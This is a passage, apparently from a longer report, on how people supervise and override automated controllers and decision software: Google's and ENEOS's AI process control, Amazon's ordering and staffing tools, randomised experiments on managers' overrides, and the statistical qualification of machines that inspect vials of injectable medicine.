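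Suppose the water must not get warmer than 45°F (about 7°C). For one action, the networks predict 44°F on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5°F. The controller adds the two to get 44.5°F and keeps the action. For another, they predict 43.8°F with a standard deviation of 1.5°F, which adds up to 45.3°F, so the controller discards the action even though its average forecast is cooler. It penalises uncertain energy forecasts in the same way when choosing among the remaining actions. About one time in twenty, it instead favours a promising action with an uncertain forecast, to learn from the result.

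The ten networks can agree on a wrong prediction. Luo and colleagues' early models had learned from a conventional controller that kept many settings the same, so their predictions depended mostly on the other readings and very little on the settings. The predictions looked accurate, and a safety reviewer who checked only the average error would have approved the models, but the predictions were useless for choosing a setting. The developers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected.

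Google's check has two layers, and neither depends on the AI's estimate of its own reliability. The cloud software applies limits that the operators define, and the local control system applies a separate set. If a software fault in the cloud produces a dangerous instruction, the local system can still reject it. Neither layer protects against a danger that both sets of limits leave out, which is also the weakness of MTR's scheduling rules.

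Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, and only human override needs a person to act at the time. If the AI breaks a limit, the system leaves AI control automatically, and does so gradually to avoid a jolt. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and their decisions override the AI's. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), a magazine report on the move to direct control, adds that a manager can see the AI's level of confidence in its proposed changes. The operators have no fixed time in which to veto a change, so the arrangement is closer to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale than to level 6.

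Google also confined the AI to a narrow range of operating conditions, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability. It planned to widen that range gradually as the technology matured.

ENEOS Materials took similar precautions when its controller began to move the valves itself. The two arrangements compare as follows.

| | Google's data centres | ENEOS Materials' column |
|---|---|---|
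| What the AI controls | Cooling equipment across the site | Two valves on one column |
| Limits on the AI | One set in the cloud, another in the local control system | Rule-based limits on the AI's actions |
| Protection outside the AI | Local control system rejects unsafe instructions | The plant's existing alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe operations |
| Who can stop it | Operators, at any time | Operators, at any time |
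| Fallback | Conventional software running on fixed rules | Conventional operation, with people adjusting the two valves |

Sakura's principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The alarms and interlocks were there before the AI and would work the same way if it failed.

The two sites differ more in their fallbacks than in their safeguards. When Google's operators switch off AI control, conventional software takes over and cools the site less efficiently. At Yokkaichi, conventional software had never managed the two valves, so an operator has to adjust them by hand again. That fallback depends on manual skill, which tends to fade without practice, and the operators may not have done the job for years.

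### Limits that are hard to write down

Both companies relied on limits outside the AI, which people had to specify. Luo and colleagues give the fullest account of that work. Their two sites were a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller adjusted 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run, and had to stay within 59 limits on those settings and 24 on the resulting conditions.

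Facility managers could easily look at a situation and tell whether something was wrong. They found it much harder to list every unacceptable situation in advance in a form a computer could use, because nobody had asked them to do so before. One temperature limit, for example, depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager.

Some of the resulting limits were too strict. Occasionally the limits conflicted, leaving the AI with no permitted action, and it had to hand control back to the conventional software. The developers also found that the conventional software sometimes took actions that the AI would have chosen if its limits had allowed them. They worked with Trane to relax those limits.

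The developers noticed some of these faults when the controller got stuck, and others only because they kept comparing the AI's decisions with the old controller's. A site that switched off its old controller completely would lose that comparison.

The two groups of limits also give different degrees of protection. The controller can guarantee that it will never request a forbidden setting, but not that the water will stay below a given temperature, because that depends on the weather, the load and the accuracy of its predictions. In the trials it broke limits on conditions about as often as the conventional controller did. That is reasonable for an office or a shopping centre, but a chemical plant also needs interlocks.

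### The operators who asked before stopping the AI

ENEOS Materials' controller first ran the column continuously for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. If operators had adjusted the valves every 15 minutes, they would have done so about 3,360 times. Control Global reports that nobody took over manually and that all the product met its specification. Yokogawa's announcement described the human role as monitoring only, with basically no intervention.

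In Yokogawa's later interview with the plant's staff, *"A world's first" is now routine*, a staff member recalls that operators telephoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI. They were a little nervous because it operated the valves in ways they had not thought of.

These operators could stop the AI but were not confident enough to do so without asking. In the same interview, staff say they had no worries about letting an AI control the plant, partly because they could stop it if something went wrong. That safeguard depended on the operators, some of whom relied on a colleague to tell them by telephone whether to stop the AI.

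The change from recommendation mode to direct control probably contributed to this. For six months, an operator who distrusted a recommended setting could choose not to apply it, and the valve stayed where it was. Under direct control, she could act on the same doubt only by interrupting a system that appeared to be working and cutting short a run that the companies would announce as a world first.

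She also had no reliable way to tell a clever move from a faulty one. Google's operators had the same difficulty in Iowa. In Luo and colleagues' trials, the controller sometimes set a chiller to 47°F even though the supplied water could not exceed 45°F. The setting was correct because the chiller's sensor read two degrees higher than the one used to check the limit, and the controller had learned to allow for the difference. A conscientious person monitoring the controller who saw only the setting and the limit would have had good reason to stop it.

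Given the telephone calls, the absence of takeovers is weaker evidence than it first appears. The AI probably did nothing that needed stopping, since the product stayed within specification throughout. But on several occasions a person considered stopping it and did not, and the published results count only takeovers. A record of the calls, with the valve movement that prompted each one, would have shown which of the AI's actions the operators could not interpret.

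Asking first was reasonable enough in this plant. People had been controlling the column at 15-minute intervals, so there was usually time for a short call, and the interlocks did not depend on the answer. But a monitor who has to ask first can't prevent much harm in a process that can become dangerous within seconds.

Luo and colleagues' trials had a better rule. The developers and Trane could each switch the AI off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, without having to show that anything was wrong. If the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, the system removed it automatically. After a manual shutdown, only Trane could turn it on again, so restarting required a deliberate decision. A plant could add a definite trigger. For example, the Yokkaichi model operates within 5% of the target liquid level, so the trigger could be any larger deviation.

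The operators now feel comfortable with the AI, and staff put its reliability at 100%. Years of good results justify a lot of trust, but an operator who feels completely comfortable is less likely to phone when a valve moves strangely, even though a future case might warrant the call.

### How much energy the controllers saved

Gamble and Gao report that Google's savings under direct control rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. They measured the electricity needed for each unit of cooling and compared it with a baseline from before AI control. They attribute the improvement to learning from more data, which is plausible because the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million.

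The saving may also have appeared to grow because of how Gamble and Gao plotted the results. Each point on their curve shows performance over the previous twelve months. If the first points included months before the AI took over, the curve would have risen as those months dropped out, even with a constant saving. For example, a steady 30% saving would appear as 12.5% if the AI had been in control for only five of the twelve months. Gamble and Gao do not say whether they left out the earlier months.

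The 30% and the 40% from 2016 measure different things, so they do not show that people did better with AI advice than the AI did alone. The 40% is the reduction in total cooling energy during tests on a live data centre, with the recommendations switched on and off. Gao says the pilot covered a couple of sites. The 30% is the average reduction in energy per unit of cooling at several sites, over a longer period and within a deliberately narrow operating range. The baselines may also differ. Operators had already adopted some of the AI's ideas by hand, and if the historical baseline includes that period, it already reflects part of the earlier gain.

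Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still calls the 40% figure the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve. Data Centre Magazine (2026) presents the 40% as a result across Google's global fleet, together with a 15% improvement in PUE. But Evans and Gao reported a 15% reduction in PUE *overhead*, the part of PUE above 1. At a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, that reduction would lower PUE to 1.17 and save 2.5% of the site's electricity. A 15% cut in PUE itself would lower it to 1.02, leaving almost no energy for cooling or anything else besides the computers.

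Luo and colleagues measured the savings most carefully, finding about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The AI and the conventional controller ran on alternate days for three months. The researchers left out the first two hours after each switch, so that one controller's effects did not count towards the other's result, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Trane had also tuned the conventional controller beforehand, which made it harder to improve on. The savings were largest in cool weather with a light load, when the equipment had spare capacity and the AI had more choices. The trials did not cover a whole year.

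*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment. It also does not count Google's data-centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public evidence may describe a system that predicts outcomes and searches for the best action. Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to Google's and call it reinforcement learning, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as reinforcement learning. The label makes little difference to the operators, who have to supervise the same behaviour either way.

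At Yokkaichi, the test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller, which had cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. The baseline is the steam previously used to keep the liquid level steady, so the figure does not apply to the whole plant. The test did not alternate between AI and human control, and Yokogawa does not report the saving in tonnes. A large saving is believable because, according to staff, the AI can work both valves at the same time and a person cannot.

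Yokogawa also lists as a benefit that the same model stayed in use after the plant was changed during maintenance. It later reported that a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different shutdowns, and the claim that the model could cope with changes to the plant depends on which is right. In 2026 Sakura told a Yokogawa conference that the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. This is the best evidence of durability in any of these cases, though it is a single sentence from the customer.

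Nearly all the evidence about these systems comes from the plants that use them and the companies that supply them. Gao co-wrote both Google announcements and then co-founded Phaidra, which sells similar controllers. Yokogawa, which began selling its controller as a service in February 2023, sponsored Control Global's coverage. Companies also have little reason to announce failed trials, so published results probably overstate what a typical site would gain.

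### Other data centres, a refinery and a petrochemical complex

Direct control has since spread to other data centres. Equinix, which rents out data-centre space, uses a learning controller that makes small changes to airflow temperature and humidity at several sites. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) explains that a separate gateway checks every setting, blocks any that would take the site outside safe operating limits, and reports the rejection to the model. Benitez, an Equinix director, says that the system saves 900 megawatt-hours a year at a Frankfurt site and that workers no longer have time to look at dashboards. If so, the people at Equinix mainly set limits, and the gateway has to stop the errors that a human monitor would otherwise watch for.

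Most of the industry is more cautious. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked 613 data-centre owners and operators which decisions they would leave to an adequately trained AI. While 71% would let it analyse sensor data and sort alarms, only 31% would let it control equipment settings within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. Donnellan and colleagues link the slow adoption to a lack of public case studies, which companies with experience withhold to avoid helping their competitors. Even so, 37% of suppliers now offer AI features, and cooling is among the leading uses, according to Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026).

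The oil company ENEOS Corporation, in the same group as ENEOS Materials, has tried direct control on a larger scale. With the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, it put an AI in continuous control of a crude oil distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery in January 2024. ENEOS (2024) says the system monitors 24 key factors, draws on as many as 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves at once, including when the refinery switches crude oils. ENEOS's undated page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the AI as in regular operation on that unit and on a butadiene extraction unit.

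Controlling thirteen valves is much harder for the AI than controlling two, and it is also much harder for people to work out why the AI has moved them. ENEOS says the system is more stable and efficient than manual operation, and has published charts of the AI holding a key value close to its target through disturbances. It gives no figure for the efficiency gain. It also does not say in its announcements how often operators intervened, or whether they first spent months entering the AI's settings by hand, as the operators at Yokkaichi did. This evidence is enough to show that the controller runs, but not to judge how well people can supervise it.

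The petrochemical company Borouge and the control-systems supplier Honeywell want to automate much of the work of a control room, and they have tested AI in live production at Borouge's Ruwais complex in the United Arab Emirates. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* reports that, based on the trial results, AI could raise efficiency by up to 20% and cut downtime by 20%. These figures are forecasts, and neither company has published measured savings from routine use.

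Honeywell (2026) announced the product, Experion Cognition, in June and planned to put it on sale in the third quarter. Its chief executive for process automation said that it brings autonomous control rooms into production, but according to the same announcement, Borouge will do further work to demonstrate the technology's potential and assess whether to extend it to other sites. The most specific result comes from several pilots, in which the system made predictions an average of five to ten minutes before alarms, which could give an operator valuable time. Honeywell does not say how many alarms the system missed or how many of its warnings were false, and an operator who receives too many false warnings will soon start to ignore them.

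Honeywell expects the product to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. At Yokkaichi, veteran operators judged the AI's instructions before it took control, and even operators who had worked the valves themselves were unsure when to stop it. A newcomer at Ruwais who had learned the job with the AI already running would have to make that decision with less experience, while watching more equipment.

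## Amazon: managers who may override the algorithm, and when that right is withdrawn

Operators at Yokkaichi could stop the AI at any time, though some telephoned first. Amazon's retail managers could also override their software easily at first, but the company gradually made this harder. In 2026 it was planning stricter limits on overrides by the managers who assign warehouse staff. How much a company loses by restricting overrides depends on how good they were, which researchers have measured at several other firms.

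### Hands off the Wheel

Vendor managers at Amazon used to look after suppliers such as the detergent brand Tide. They worked out how much stock each warehouse needed and when, negotiated prices and placed orders. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes how software took over these tasks. In 2012 Amazon's senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to do them. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, took on the effort to automate them, which staff called Project Yoda.

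Textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. Herbrich's team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of Amazon's staff. Once the predictions were good enough, Amazon displayed them in the vendor managers' ordering tools. In this recommendation mode, managers still decided what to buy. In 2015 the project became Hands off the Wheel, and the software began making those decisions.

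At first, managers could easily override the software. According to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, a manager who heard from a brand about a coming marketing campaign could increase the order to meet demand the software had not predicted. Later, anyone who overrode the software had to justify it, and the company's push to automate made managers reluctant to do so. Kantrowitz adds that senior leaders set high targets for the share of decisions that staff left untouched, and that some overrides needed a category manager's approval.

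Amazon therefore discouraged overrides without abolishing them. A manager who corrected a bad order had to justify the change and perhaps get a senior colleague to agree, whereas leaving the order alone required no explanation and helped her department reach its target. This would make overrides rarer even if the software did not improve, so a fall in their number is weak evidence of the software's quality.

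The software probably improved. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg that "the numbers don't lie" and that the automated model was better. She also told Kantrowitz that managers lost the freedom to decide what to order for a big holiday. But neither Bloomberg nor Kantrowitz gives figures comparing the orders managers changed with those they left alone.

In about 2016, vendor managers also stopped negotiating the terms of "lightning deals", which are short sales of popular products. Suppliers instead entered their offers in an online portal, which determined whether Amazon would accept the deal and how many units it would buy.

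### Fewer buyers, with more products each

In a second excerpt, published by TheWrap, Kantrowitz writes that vendor managers became "auditors". Herbrich said that a manager once handled a few hundred products and now handles between 10,000 and 100,000, though an Amazon spokesperson said these numbers were only an example. If they are roughly right, a manager who works 40 hours a week now has at most about 14 seconds a week for each product.

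At that scale a manager can do more good by correcting the data the software receives than by correcting its orders one at a time. Herbrich describes how Amazon's system was failing to produce forecasts for some basic fashion products, including white socks, which should be easy to predict. He ordered a review of the data and found 58,000 colour categories, many created by misspellings and non-standard spellings. When his team standardised the colours, the forecasts returned to normal. Entering a sensible order for white socks by hand would have solved the problem for only that product.

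The fault was also unusually easy to notice because the forecasts were missing. If the misspellings had only made the forecasts somewhat too low, the first sign might have been several managers raising their sock orders. A company that discourages overrides loses some of these warnings.

Accounts differ on what happened to the staff. Amazon says, on a page that draws on Kantrowitz's work, that the purpose was to reassign people to build new products rather than to eliminate jobs. Many vendor managers did become product or programme managers. But one former employee told Kantrowitz that in some product categories he knew of, a team of 12 had shrunk to three within two years. Bloomberg reported that Amazon would need fewer people to run its retail business and presented this as an advantage over Walmart and Target, which gives competitors a reason to cut the same roles. Automation may have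 put few people out of work, but it removed most of the people who knew the suppliers well enough to question an order.

### Warehouse managers and the staffing software

The second dispute is about staffing. Warehouse managers decide how many workers each area needs and move them as package volume changes. Amazon has been testing several tools that advise them on these decisions. One, DOPLERS, calculates staffing plans. Another, Full Facility Load Balancing, checks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026).

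According to internal documents, this second tool could save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. That comes to about $28 an hour, so the projected saving appears to be almost entirely pay. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

In July 2026 Business Insider reported, based on planning documents and workplace Slack messages, that some managers were ignoring or evading the software. A Chinese-language summary, IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), gives many of the details. According to Amazon's documents, some sites assigned too many people, altered time records to hide hours, or used loopholes in the system. Soon after the company first tested enforcement, a manager asked on Slack for someone to turn it off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes a product manager agreed to suspend it. Other managers wanted warehouse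 leaders to have their own off switch, which the operators at Yokkaichi had from the start.

The managers mainly argued that they could see things on the warehouse floor that the software could not. They complained that it cut staff after a brief dip in packages, took people away from urgent work, and left packages circulating through the building when workers should have dealt with them the first time. One manager asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavily built man was much better at a particular task than a small 67-year-old woman. Differences between workers matter, and the software may well miss them, but a manager's judgement about them can also be prejudice about age or sex, so Amazon would have good reason to check it.

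Managers also have an incentive to keep more people than they need, to protect output in their own area. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (2010) similarly notes that supermarket managers may depart from automated order advice if they think it is poor, or if their incentives differ from the system's aim of minimising cost. An override that makes sense for the manager can therefore be wasteful for the company, even when both have the same information.

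Amazon's planners concluded that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model. They also argued that without enforcement nobody could properly measure the algorithm's accuracy. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), one document stated that "hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026". The plans included limits on how far managers could depart from the recommendations. One measure of success was a fall in manual interventions, so the project could succeed by that measure even if packages moved more slowly.

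Amazon told Business Insider that the story's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document. It also said the Slack channel it had set up to collect feedback on the pilot represented only a few managers. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which retells the Business Insider report, also describes the stricter controls as a plan.

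Both accounts could be accurate, since Amazon could give managers the final say during a pilot and still intend to move to enforcement afterward. If Amazon carries out the plan, its warehouse managers will have less authority than the Hong Kong planners, who can still reject a schedule at their weekly meeting.

### Which changes make a forecast better

The best-known study of overrides concerns demand forecasts, where a company can compare both the software's forecast and the manager's with actual sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from a retailer and three manufacturers, which made medicines, food and household cleaning products. At each company, software produced a forecast that staff could then adjust.

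At the three manufacturers, adjustments improved accuracy only slightly on average, reducing the mean absolute percentage error (the average gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of sales) by 3.6 percentage points, according to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007). Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make a large change only when they have a strong reason, because they will look foolish if it goes wrong. Forecasters seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were still doing their job.

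Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, as when the software forecasts 600 units, a manager raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, especially about sales promotions. They calculate that if the manufacturers had allowed only downward changes, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. They don't recommend banning upward changes, because some promotions do raise sales.

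The retailer's forecasters often entered more than they expected to sell so that the shop would rarely run out. If the software predicted sales of 500, for example, they might enter 550. The researchers treated these entries as sales estimates, which made the upward adjustments look very inaccurate, doubling the average error from 32% to 65%. Amazon could make the same mistake if a manager kept two spare people for emergencies and it judged that decision by how many people an average hour requires.

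The figure of 60,000 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), lists 66,068 complete records, of which 55,740 came from the retailer. The findings about the manufacturers therefore rest on roughly 10,000 forecasts, which is still a lot.

### Keeping the machine's original decision

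Any company can run this kind of comparison if it saves the software's forecast before a manager changes it. Suppose a shop's manager changes four forecasts for the coming week. For each one, the shop records the software's forecast, her forecast and her reason, and later adds the actual sales. The shop has enough stock for every customer who wants to buy a product.

| Product | Software's forecast | Manager's forecast | Her reason | Sales | Software's error | Manager's error |
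|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden hoses | 400 | 700 | Television advertisement | 680 | 280 | 20 |
| Fan heaters | 900 | 600 | Rival's clearance sale | 650 | 250 | 50 |
| Kettles | 500 | 530 | "Looks low" | 490 | 10 | 40 |
| Umbrellas | 300 | 320 | "Looks low" | 290 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | | | | | 550 | 140 |

The overrides reduced the total error from 550 to 140, so banning them would be a mistake. But the two changes made for no specific reason raised the error on those products from 20 to 70. If the shop had accepted only the changes that responded to a known event, the total would have been 90.

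A real company would need hundreds of cases of each kind before it changed its rules. It would also have to put a price on the errors, since running out of heaters and having too many cost different amounts. And it would need managers to record honestly why they overrode the algorithm. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record why they adjusted forecasts, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

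### When an override changes its own result

The comparison works in the table because the manager's forecast had no effect on how many people wanted a heater. It fails when the shop orders only as many as she forecasts. Suppose the software again predicts sales of 900 heaters, she cuts this to 600, and 850 customers want one. The shop sells 600 and turns 250 people away. Measured against sales, her forecast was exactly right and the software's was 300 too high, but measured against what customers wanted, hers was 250 too low and the software's only 50 too high.

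The same effect could have made some of the manufacturers' downward adjustments look better than they were, if any manufacturer ran short of stock after lowering a forecast. It could also have distorted Herbrich's simulations at Amazon, because the previous year's sales depended partly on what the managers had ordered.

Overrides are even harder to judge in warehouse staffing. Suppose the software recommends moving five people away from unloading, the manager refuses, and no backlog forms. The manager can argue that keeping the five people there prevented a backlog, and the software's developers can argue that four of them had nothing to do. Saving the original recommendation doesn't settle the argument, because nobody saw what would have happened if the five had moved.

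A company can work around this problem by asking managers for their overrides as usual and then blocking a random share of them. It still can't tell what would have happened in any single case, but the blocked and allowed cases will be alike on average, so a difference in results will show what the overrides were worth.

### Experiments that blocked overrides at random

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested the effect of buyers' overrides at a US car parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended which poorly selling products stores should stop stocking, and the buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

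The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, mainly because most of the parts were old. They did harm only for parts that were well established or in decline. For new parts with growing sales, they raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The software had little sales history for these new parts, while the buyers had better information. Dealers usually repair cars that are still under warranty and get the parts from manufacturers, so a manufacturer knows which parts are failing before an outside retailer sells many of them. Buyers learned which parts were failing by talking to their suppliers.

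*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment with the opposite overall result. Merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which still made the final calculation. Their changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation.

Herbrich said, roughly, that Amazon's vendor managers had learned to correct a machine's inputs and leave its outputs alone. The two experiments don't prove that people should always work this way, because the merchants were making different decisions with different tools. In both experiments, human knowledge was most valuable for new products. In the web appendix to the later study, Kesavan and colleagues divide 17,476 products into ten equal groups by the profit they had earned the year before. The top two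 groups account for about 97% of the net gain from the merchants' changes, and in some of the low-earning groups the changes slightly reduced profit, so the chain could have spared its merchants most of the work and lost very little.

At the fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets the discounts and managers can step in to lower a price further, an arrangement known as management by exception. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) used the company's own forecasts to rank the managers' overrides by likely profitability. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

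In a first 15-day experiment, the researchers randomly blocked some of the less promising half of the overrides on about 33,000 products, without telling the managers who had proposed them. Where overrides were blocked, prices were 30% higher, revenue was 60% lower and profit was 237% higher. The profit increase is so large partly because the products had probably been making almost no profit. One weakness of the managers' pricing was that it applied the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm could vary the discount.

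A second experiment covered about 650,000 products for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their quality. Among the products where managers had tried to override the algorithm, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly overall. Blocking the more promising half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the other half appeared to raise it, though the increase was not statistically significant.

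So Zalando could do better by screening overrides than by accepting or refusing them all. Letting an algorithm screen objections to its own prices carries some risk, because it may give a low rank to an override based on a fashion trend missing from its data. The experiments suggest that the ranking was still useful on average. However, two weeks is a short time in fashion, and a discount that looks wasteful in March may prevent coats from being left unsold in May.

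### A fairer test for the warehouse tools

Amazon's planners had a reasonable point that they could not measure the algorithm while managers kept overriding it. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it could no longer see what happens when managers decide. It could instead enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and let managers decide on the others, then compare late packages and injuries as well as hours worked. Randomizing whole shifts would be better than randomizing single decisions, since moving five people out of unloading also affects the area that receives them. Managers would still need a way to stop the software in an emergency, and Amazon would have to count those stoppages as part of the result.

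Part of the necessary record already exists elsewhere in the company. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a separate tool that prepares weekly staffing assumptions, such as attendance and packages per hour, for more than 100 sorting centres. Local staff can propose overrides. The tool approves small changes automatically and sends larger ones to a regional manager, who sees their projected effect. The tool also logs the old value, the new value, the reason and the person responsible. According to AWS, it has cut each planner's work on these assumptions from more than ten hours a week to three or four.

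Sending large overrides to a manager is a reasonable safeguard against costly mistakes. But at the manufacturers Fildes and colleagues studied, the large changes were useful and the small ones were mostly a waste of time. If the same is true of staffing, the tool accepts the least useful overrides without review, while regional managers decide each Wednesday whether to refuse the most useful ones. Amazon could use its log to find out if it sometimes chose at random whether to accept an override.

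## Inspecting injectable medicines: when a machine may replace the inspector

Amazon's planners and warehouse managers disagree about whether software or a manager makes better staffing decisions, and they have not agreed on a test to settle it. Manufacturers of injectable medicines must settle a similar question before a machine may replace the people who check vials for particles and cracks. They have to show that the machine finds defects at least as well as those people do. In the EU, this condition comes from Annex 1 of the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). PDA Letter, an industry magazine, quotes the requirement that automated inspection "be equal to, or better than, manual inspection methods".

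### How people inspect vials

An injection can carry a glass splinter or a fibre into the patient, and a crack in the vial can let in bacteria. *Visual Inspection of Injectable Products* (Shabushnig, 2022) attributes about a third of US recall notices for sterile injectable drugs between 2017 and 2021 to visible particles. Manufacturers therefore inspect every container, not just a sample.

*Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), an industry guide to inspecting medicines given by injection or infusion, describes the usual routine. The inspector holds the vial under a bright light and turns it slowly, so that any particles swirl up without bubbles forming, then looks at it for about five seconds against a white background and five against a black one. The guide recommends a break of at least five minutes after every half hour, and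 no more than four hours of inspection a day. At ten seconds a vial, an inspector can check at most 1,440 vials a day.

Even a careful inspector will sometimes pass a vial that she rejected an hour earlier, perhaps because the particle has settled or drifted out of view. USP's *〈1790〉 Visual Inspection of Injections*, a chapter of the US standards for medicines, calls inspection a probabilistic process, in which the chance of detection varies with the product and with the particle's size, shape, colour and density. Posset and colleagues count a particle as readily visible if it is at least 150 micrometres (0.15 mm) across, a size that people can detect in a clear solution at least 70% of the time. An inspector who is doing her job properly could therefore still miss such a particle three times in ten.

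Human inspectors also have to pass a test. Shabushnig describes typical test kits of 300 to 500 containers, including 30 to 50 with known defects. New inspectors should pass three times in a row and reject no more than 5% of the good containers. The manufacturer can then estimate what share of defective containers its inspectors catch. The published accounts of MTR's planners include no similar estimate.

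### The Knapp and Kushner test

In 1980, Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published the method most commonly used to compare machines with inspectors. *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023), an article from the industry association A3P, explains how the drug company LEO Pharma applied the method to a new machine at its site in Vernouillet, France.

LEO Pharma assembled a kit in which 10% of the containers held a particle of glass, steel, rubber, plastic or fibre. The particles varied in size. Five inspectors each inspected the whole kit ten times, giving 50 verdicts on each container. A container's rejection probability is the share of those verdicts that were rejections. For example, a container rejected 35 times has a rejection probability of 0.7.

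These probabilities divide the kit into three zones. Containers that people reject less than 30% of the time form the acceptance zone, those from 30% up to 70% form the grey zone, and those at 70% or more form the reject zone. Only the reject zone counts towards the result. The company averages the inspectors' rejection probabilities for the containers in that zone, then runs the same containers through the machine repeatedly and averages its rejection probabilities. The machine qualifies if its average is at least as high as the inspectors'.

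Here is a made-up example with five vials in the reject zone.

| Vial | Inspectors' rejection rate | Machine's rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The machine passes, although it is worse than the inspectors on vial A. Suppose A contains a pale fibre and the other four contain dark particles. Out of 1,000 vials like A, the inspectors would let 300 through and the machine 400.

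Whether that matters depends on how common such vials are. The average gives every vial in the kit the same weight, so fibres count for a fifth of the result. If they made up 60% of the defective vials in production, the inspectors would miss 210 of every 1,000 defective vials and the machine 250. The machine does worse overall once fibres account for more than a third of real defects. A company could therefore pass or fail the same machine by changing the mix of defects in its kit.

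Posset and colleagues recommend comparing the machine with people separately for each category of defect, which would expose a weakness on fibres. They sensibly don't require it to match people on every container, because even after the machine and people have each inspected a vial 50 times, a difference of 35 rejections to 30 could easily be chance. The kit needs several vials with each kind of defect to show whether the machine is bad at finding it.

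Using more vials also reduces the number of repeat inspections. A3P uses statistical tables that Knapp later produced with Lee Abramson. If people and machine both reject 88% on average, a kit with 80 containers in the reject zone needs at least 12 inspections of each, while a kit with 30 needs 31. LEO Pharma wanted fewer repeats because staff had to check the machine's images to confirm that it had rejected each container for the particle and not for a harmless air bubble, which the product can contain. The first tests produced about 4,000 image sequences.

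### What the baseline leaves out

A machine that rejected every vial would score a perfect 1.0 in the reject zone, so the manufacturer also has to limit false rejects, the good vials that the machine throws away. The test excludes the grey zone. If inspectors reject a certain kind of vial half the time and the machine never does, the machine can still qualify, although patients would receive twice as many of those vials as before. LEO Pharma could run the grey-zone containers through the machine for information, but those runs did not affect the test result.

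The standard a machine must beat depends on how well the inspectors perform when tested. Shabushnig recommends testing them at the end of a shift, when they are most tired. Posset and colleagues doubt that this reproduces ordinary fatigue, since people whose jobs depend on an exam are nervous and alert. If they are right, inspectors do better in the test than on a normal afternoon, and the machine has to beat a higher standard than the work it replaces. The choice of vials also favours the inspectors slightly, because some borderline vials reach the reject zone only because the inspectors happened to catch them unusually often. Both effects make it harder for a machine to qualify, which is safer than making it too easy.

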